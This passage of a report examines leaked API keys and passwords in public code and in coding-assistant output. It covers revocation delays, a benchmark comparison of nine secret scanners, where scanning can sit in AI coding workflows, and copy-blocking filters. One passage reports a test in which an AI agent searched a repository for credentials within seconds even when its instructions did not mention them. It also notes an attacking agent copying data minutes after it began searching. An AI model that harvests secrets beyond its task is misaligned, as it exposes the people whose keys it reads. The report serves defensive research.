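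Truffle Security also went beyond an identity check in its AWS study by requesting the names of each user's permissions, the account's contact details, its budget alerts and one month's spending. It did not open stored files, and it published only totals. It identified the owners of 10,260 of the 10,616 keys and set out to notify them before publication.

### Why notified keys often stay live

Revoking a key disables every copy of it, including those in datasets and any that a model has memorized, so there is no need to retrain the model.

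The issuing service can revoke a key faster than its owner can, if it learns of the leak. GitHub's partner program lets services register the formats of their keys. GitHub then searches every public commit for these formats, and the service decides what to do about a match. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab and Bitbucket, which have no comparable program for partners. Part of the difference may be because strangers try keys from GitHub much more often, which gives owners who notice the misuse a reason to revoke them.

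AWS often restricts a leaked key instead of disabling it. It notifies the owner and attaches a quarantine policy that blocks some actions. In the August test, 929 of 7,590 working user keys carried this policy. On 112 of them, the policy was a version that AWS stopped using in 2023, so their owners had ignored the warning for about three years. All 929 still passed the identity check despite the restrictions.

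Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on every upload to a public repository and emails the user if the scan finds a working credential. Hugging Face also automatically revokes its own tokens if an organization with an Enterprise plan uploads them to a public repository. Ayrey still found 787 working Hugging Face tokens in public datasets. Most were in text scraped from elsewhere, and others came from accounts without an Enterprise plan.

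There can be very little time to revoke a leaked credential. Truffle Security published decoy AWS keys on three sites, and strangers tried the one on GitHub 43 times within an hour. In the attack Microsoft disclosed, the agent was copying data five minutes after it began searching GitHub. Truffle Security also built a program that tests newly uploaded GitHub tokens and revokes the ones that work. In a demonstration, this took 12 seconds.

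Owners are much slower, even when someone tells them about an exposed key. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails about the keys on websites, and 58% bounced. Within 14 days, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. After 172 days it had fallen by 44%. Truffle Security reported the 22,000 keys it had found on GitLab and Bitbucket to users and the services, and 80.9% still worked six months later.

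Some owners seem to think that deleting the key from the page is enough. The median spending of three cents suggests that others have abandoned the account. A key in active use is hard to revoke because replacing it takes work. According to GitGuardian, the same key may be in several repositories, build systems and finished software images, and many teams leave it alone for fear of breaking something. The programmer who leaked the key may not even have permission to revoke it.

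Services can revoke keys without waiting for the owners, but they risk shutting down a customer's working program. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about the leaked private keys that matched website certificates, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and they revoked all of them.

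## Scanners around a code model: measured accuracy and placement

Owners often take weeks or months to revoke a leaked credential, so a scanner helps most if it finds the credential before anyone uploads it. Its usefulness depends on how many credentials it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and where it runs between the model's suggestion and the hosted repository.

### Nine scanners on the same 818 repositories

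In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran nine scanners on the repositories in SecretBench, the labeled collection that Rahman and colleagues later used to train a classifier. SecretBench contains 15,084 real credentials, but many are copies of the same string in different files and commits, and only 4,457 are distinct.

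The researchers therefore measured recall in two ways. The strict measure requires a scanner to report every copy of a credential in the right commit, file and line, while the lenient one only requires it to find each credential somewhere in the repository. The precision figures in the table are calculated from the researchers' alert counts.

| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, lenient | Recall, strict |
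|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| git-secrets (AWS) | 94,491 | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% | Not measured |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% | 1% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% | Not measured |

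Five of the nine scanners had a precision below 7%. About one in 324 SpectralOps alerts was correct.

The paper's text gives GitHub's scanner a recall of 6%, which matches neither recall figure in its own results. The reported F1 of 48% is consistent only with the lenient recall figure of 36%, and even that is probably too high. The researchers counted 1,292 correct alerts but 1,606 different credentials found, so some alerts must have matched more than one credential. They compared strings by similarity because scanners print the same key differently, but different private keys can also look similar because they all begin with nearly the same header. If each correct alert matched only one credential, the recall would be at most 29%.

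SecretBench is also biased toward Gitleaks and TruffleHog, because its makers used these two scanners to find the candidates. If another scanner found a real credential that is not in the collection, the alert counted as a false positive. Basak and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

The mix of credentials helps Gitleaks too. Private keys make up 63% of the 4,457 credentials, and Gitleaks found 99% of them. Without private keys, Gitleaks' lenient recall falls from 88% to 69%, while the lenient recall of GitHub's scanner rises to 42%. Only 60 of the credentials are passwords, the type scanners find hardest, so the overall figures barely reflect how well scanners detect them.

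The best scanner depends on the type of credential. TruffleHog found 65 of 66 database and server addresses that contain credentials, while Gitleaks found 27. For passwords, Gitleaks found 51 of 60 and TruffleHog found 10. Basak and colleagues therefore advise programmers to choose a scanner based on the types of credentials in their project.

They also advise against relying on a single scanner. TruffleHog found 438 credentials that neither Gitleaks nor ggshield reported. If these are all different from the ones Gitleaks found, running both TruffleHog and Gitleaks would raise recall from 88% with Gitleaks alone to 97%.

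They also report an overlap figure that can't be right as it stands, which is that Gitleaks found only 18% of the credentials that ggshield found. Gitleaks missed 556 of the 4,457, so it must have found at least 1,512 of ggshield's 2,068, or 73%. The overlap count may have treated one private key as two when the scanners printed it with different line breaks. The 438 could contain the same error.

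### Causes of the errors

Basak and colleagues read 50 false alarms and 50 missed credentials from each scanner. Many false alarms came from broad patterns. One rule in Whispers matched any variable name ending in "key" or "token", whatever the value. TruffleHog reported part of a web address, `add-a-file-using-the-`, as a GitLab token, because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" was nearby. Commit IDs and long phrases without spaces passed the entropy tests.

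Scanners missed credentials because of faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped files. TruffleHog had no rules for two services whose keys were in the collection. To avoid false alarms, ggshield skipped HTML files, which contained 1,337 of the 15,084 credentials.

With live verification, TruffleHog reports only credentials that a service has accepted. This setting cut its output from about 91,000 alerts to 611 and raised its precision from 6% to 90%. The remaining errors included dummy server addresses with the password "password". About 550 of the 611 alerts were correct, so this setting found at most 12% of the 4,457 credentials. Many of the credentials it missed had probably expired.

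### How scanners have changed since the test

The comparison used scanner versions from 2022 and early 2023, when 66 companies had registered their key formats with GitHub. By November 2026, GitHub had more than 150 partners and patterns for over 500 types of secrets, according to the Russian news report *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает* (Antipov, 2026).

GitHub's scanner also no longer relies only on known formats. *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes a language model that searches for passwords. GitHub released it to all paying customers of the feature in October 2024 and replaced it with the smaller ModernBERT classifier in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, the change cut the median scan time by 86% and the cost of running the model by more than 98%. In an experiment, the share of alerts that customers accepted as correct rose by 11.5%, after GitHub adjusted for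 owners who close many alerts at once.

The more recent comparisons by Mishra and Gorijala, who each wrote a competing scanner, used different test data, so they can't show how much each of the nine scanners has improved.

Secret scanners still have some of the weaknesses they had in 2023. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes a study of Claude Code settings files by the security company Apiiro. If a programmer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command in these files, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 such files on public GitHub, containing 2,539 credentials. Gitleaks and TruffleHog missed most of the passwords in these commands, such as one after `mysql -p`, because the passwords had no known prefix and didn't look random.

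### Why the figures may not carry over to model output

In SecretBench, more than two thirds of the candidate strings are commit IDs, other identifiers and random text. A scanner can reject many of these with narrower patterns. But the typical false candidate in a model's output is an invented key that has the format of a real one, so even a perfect pattern matches it.

If a scanner had flagged every plausible key in the Copilot test, only about 7 in 100 alerts would have pointed to a confirmed copy. The true share of copies is somewhat higher, because some copied keys are no longer public, but 75% precision on repositories is no reason to expect 75% on Copilot's output.

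The recall figures may not carry over to model output either. None of the 18 types in the Copilot test was a private key, the type that accounts for most of Gitleaks' 88% recall. Model output may also be easier to scan in some cases, because a code model usually writes a key next to a descriptive name such as `api_key`, which helps a keyword rule.

Whether an alert for an invented key is a mistake depends on the alert's purpose. It wastes the time of a security team investigating leaks, but it helps a programmer who is still editing the file, because a working key will probably replace the invented one. The maker of a coding assistant might therefore want the alert to suggest an environment variable without claiming that anything has leaked.

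As agents write more of the code on GitHub, scanners of hosted repositories will also find more invented keys. Live verification can filter out most of these, but only for key types that have a working test.

### Five points at which a scanner can run

A string generated by a model can pass through five checkpoints before it reaches a public repository. The delays in the table are rough estimates of what users will tolerate.

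| Point | Text available | Tolerable delay | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, before display | The suggestion, the prompt and the open file | A fraction of a second | The assistant's software, which can hide the string |
| File as written | Changed files, commands and their output | Seconds, or minutes for a full review | The agent, the programmer or both |
| Commit | The changed lines and the whole project on the programmer's computer | A few seconds | The programmer |
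| Upload | All new commits, including lines that a later one deletes | Seconds | The programmer or agent, who can correct the commits |
| Hosted repository | Every file and the full history | Minutes to hours | The repository's owners, its security team and sometimes the issuing service |

#### Before the suggestion appears

Before the programmer accepts a suggestion, the company that runs the assistant has the prompt, the probability of each token and, if it trained the model, the training data. Scanners that run later have only the suggested text. The company can use the prompt to recognize a key that the programmer typed, and it could use the probabilities to look for the long runs of near-certain tokens that Nie and colleagues found in memorized keys.

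Huang and colleagues suggest running their four filters on the model's output. This avoids retraining the model, but the company has to check every suggestion, including the many that programmers ignore. A format check alone takes little compute. Live verification would be slow and would continually send the model's strings to outside services.

GitHub already checks some AI-generated output for secrets through its MCP server, a program that coding agents use to read and change repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, as quoted in Cantina's *How to catch secret leaks in AI coding workflows before commit*, push protection on the server "blocks secrets in AI-generated responses" and in actions such as creating an issue. This check doesn't cover suggestions that never pass through the server.

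#### While an agent works on the files

An agent can leak a credential before it writes any code, for example by reading a settings file and sending its contents to the company that runs the model. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) describes a GitGuardian tool that scans at three points in a session. It scans the prompt before the programmer's software sends it, and it scans commands, file reads and calls to other programs before the agent carries them out. It can block any of these. It also scans the output of each command, but only after the command has run, so at that point it just notifies the programmer. These checks mainly protect the programmer's own keys. They don't scan the model's answers, so they would miss a memorized key that the model only displays in an answer.

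Other checks scan the code the agent has written. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has scanned its own changes for credentials since October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). If it finds one, it tries to fix the problem and mentions this in the summary of its pull request (its proposed change). The agent gets the alert first, and a person may learn of it only from the summary.

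Agents from other companies can use the same scanner. @IT's *AIで「うっかりコミット」による機密情報漏えいを防ぐ GitHub MCPの新機能* (2026) describes a preview of this feature, which began on March 17, 2026. A programmer asks the agent to check the current changes, the agent sends the code to GitHub through the MCP server, and GitHub returns the location of each credential it finds. The repository's owner must first turn on GitHub's paid Secret Protection.

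On November 17, 2026, GitHub extended this kind of check to more of its products. Antipov reports that Copilot's security review now combines patterns for known types of secrets with a model that uses the surrounding code to find passwords. It works in Copilot's command-line program and app, in agents that other developers build with GitHub's software development kit, and in Copilot's code review. Programmers can start it with the command `/security-review`, or an agent can run it before finishing a task.

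The new check is off by default and uses paid credits. It covers only current changes, so it can't find a key committed last year. It doesn't protect programmers who don't know about the setting, who probably include many Copilot users.

#### At commit

Six of the nine scanners in the 2023 comparison could run as a pre-commit hook, a script that Git starts on the programmer's computer before saving a commit. The hook can read the whole project, including files the programmer never uploads. If the hook blocks the commit, the credential stays out of the project's history, and its owner usually does not need to revoke it.

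Each programmer has to install the hook and can skip it. Basak and colleagues cite a survey at one company in which programmers bypassed scanner alerts because so many were false. A scanner with a precision of 2% is therefore a poor choice for the hook, even if its recall is good.

#### At upload

Push protection runs when the programmer uploads finished commits to GitHub, although *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* describes it as running at commit time. If it blocks the upload, the programmer has to rewrite every commit that contains the key before trying again.

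GitHub runs push protection on its own servers, so users don't need to install anything. GitHub claims in *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) that it prevented 17,000 potential leaks in its first year or so and saved more than 95,000 hours of work, or about five and a half hours per leak.

The number of leaks has grown since then. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* counts over a million leaks in the first eight weeks of 2024, about 12 per minute. Help Net Security reports that in October 2026, GitHub put the rate at one new credential in public code roughly every two seconds, or 30 per minute. The two counts may cover different types of credentials.

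GitHub attributes the growth to the amount of code. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of public uploads it screened rose by a factor of 2.84, and the number containing credentials rose by a factor of 2.59. It found no statistically detectable trend in the share of uploads containing credentials. GitHub writes on its blog that developers are "being outpaced" rather than becoming more careless.

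This result seems to conflict with GitGuardian's finding that commits written with Claude Code leaked credentials at twice the usual rate. If such commits became much more common, the overall share should have risen. But GitHub counted uploads, which can contain many commits, and included only credential types with a known format. Passwords and other credentials without a known format could have become more common without affecting GitHub's figure.

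#### On the hosted repository

A scanner that runs after the upload doesn't need to be fast. In the 2023 test, Gitleaks took 46 minutes to search the full history of a sample of 15 repositories. A scanner at this stage can also compare files and find old leaks, which the earlier checks can't do.

Copilot reviews code after it is uploaded and before it is merged into the project. The review normally takes about four minutes, or 12 in its most thorough setting, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). In a public repository, any credential in the uploaded code is already visible during that time.

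Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a GitGuardian test of how quickly an attacker's agent could find such credentials. The researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an AI agent access to it without a secret scanner. Whenever the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key that the next commit had deleted. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials.

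By comparison, owners who revoke a key by hand take an average of about 40 days, according to GitHub's October figures, and about one in five exposed credentials stays active for more than 90 days. GitHub's own security team needed nine months to clear its backlog. According to GitHub, the team had found more than 20,000 credentials in over 15,000 of the company's repositories and had to work out who was responsible for each.

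### Filters that block copies of public code

Copilot has an optional filter that compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. CodeWhisperer had a similar option. These filters look for copied passages, whereas a secret scanner looks for strings in a credential format, wherever they came from.

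Huang and colleagues switched the filters on and repeated their test with the 900 files.

| Tool and filter | Plausible keys | Share restored exactly (strong memorization) | Share found elsewhere on GitHub (weak memorization) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, off | 2,702 | 4% | 4% |
| Copilot, on | 1,396 | 2% | 3% |
| CodeWhisperer, off | 129 | 9% | 5% |
| CodeWhisperer, on | 130 | 9% | 5% |

The filter cut Copilot's count of memorized keys by more than half, from 200 to about 70 (5% of 1,396). Because the published shares are rounded, the exact filtered count could be from about 56 to 84. For CodeWhisperer, the number hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the number of memorized keys fell only by a small margin, which is true of the shares but not of Copilot's count.

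Copilot's filter also removed about 47% of the plausible keys that the researchers could not find on GitHub. Most of these keys were presumably invented, so they had no public copy to match. The filter probably removed them because the code around the gap came from public files, so the suggestion in context nearly matched the original passage even with a different key.

The test therefore probably makes the filter look better than it would be in a private project. Suppose Copilot writes a memorized AWS key ID into new code. The ID has 20 characters, so the other 130 characters in the comparison come from a program that has never been public. The full passage matches nothing, even though the ID is an exact copy. A private key is an exception because it often has about 1,700 characters, so it fills the whole comparison and can match whatever code surrounds it.

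Shortening the comparison to 20 characters would not solve this. Ordinary code is full of short sequences that also occur in thousands of public files, so the filter would hide a large share of useful suggestions.

A more precise method would combine the two approaches. The company could search its training data for strings in a credential format and store a hash of each one. When the model writes a string in such a format, the software would look up its hash in the list. A list of a million 32-byte hashes takes up only 32 megabytes, so the lookup would be fast. This method would let invented keys through and catch memorized ones whatever the surrounding code, even after the original had disappeared from GitHub. It would still miss credential types that the patterns don't cover and keys with one wrong character. The company could also remove the same strings before training, but the list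 would help with models it has already trained.

### Five strings and five checks

The table applies the main checks to five strings that a coding assistant might write. Each is assumed to have a known format and, if the service requires one, a matching second half. The documentation examples are AWS's sample key ID and the Stripe test keys from the Copilot experiment.

| String | Format pattern | Entropy score | Placeholder filter | Live verification | Search of public code |
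|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized key, live | Match | High | Keeps it | Accepted | Found, if still public |
| Memorized key, revoked | Match | High | Keeps it | Refused | Found, if still public |
| Invented key | Match | Usually high | Keeps it | Refused | Not found |
| Documentation example | Match | High | Drops AWS's, keeps Stripe's | AWS's refused, Stripe's accepted | Found in many files |
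| Developer's own key | Match | High | Keeps it | Accepted | Not found, unless it has leaked |

The format and entropy columns are nearly the same in every row. These checks can find candidate credentials in a text, but they can't tell the five cases apart. The one exception is that a checksum exposes most invented GitHub tokens.

The Stripe examples get the same results as a memorized live key in all five columns. No automatic check here shows that Stripe published them on purpose. To identify them, a scanner needs a list of known examples, or a person has to find the page they came from. AWS's sample ID is easier to recognize because it contains a word that marks it as a sample and it does not work.

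A revoked key and an invented one differ only in the last column, and the difference disappears when the owner deletes the public copy.

Live verification gives the strongest evidence that the developer's own key is a serious leak, because the key works, while a search of public code gives the weakest, because nobody else has the key yet. If the developer uploads the file to a public repository, the last column changes to "found," and a later researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the key. Only a comparison with the prompt and the files the assistant had read would show where the key came from. The assistant's software can make that comparison before it displays the suggestion.
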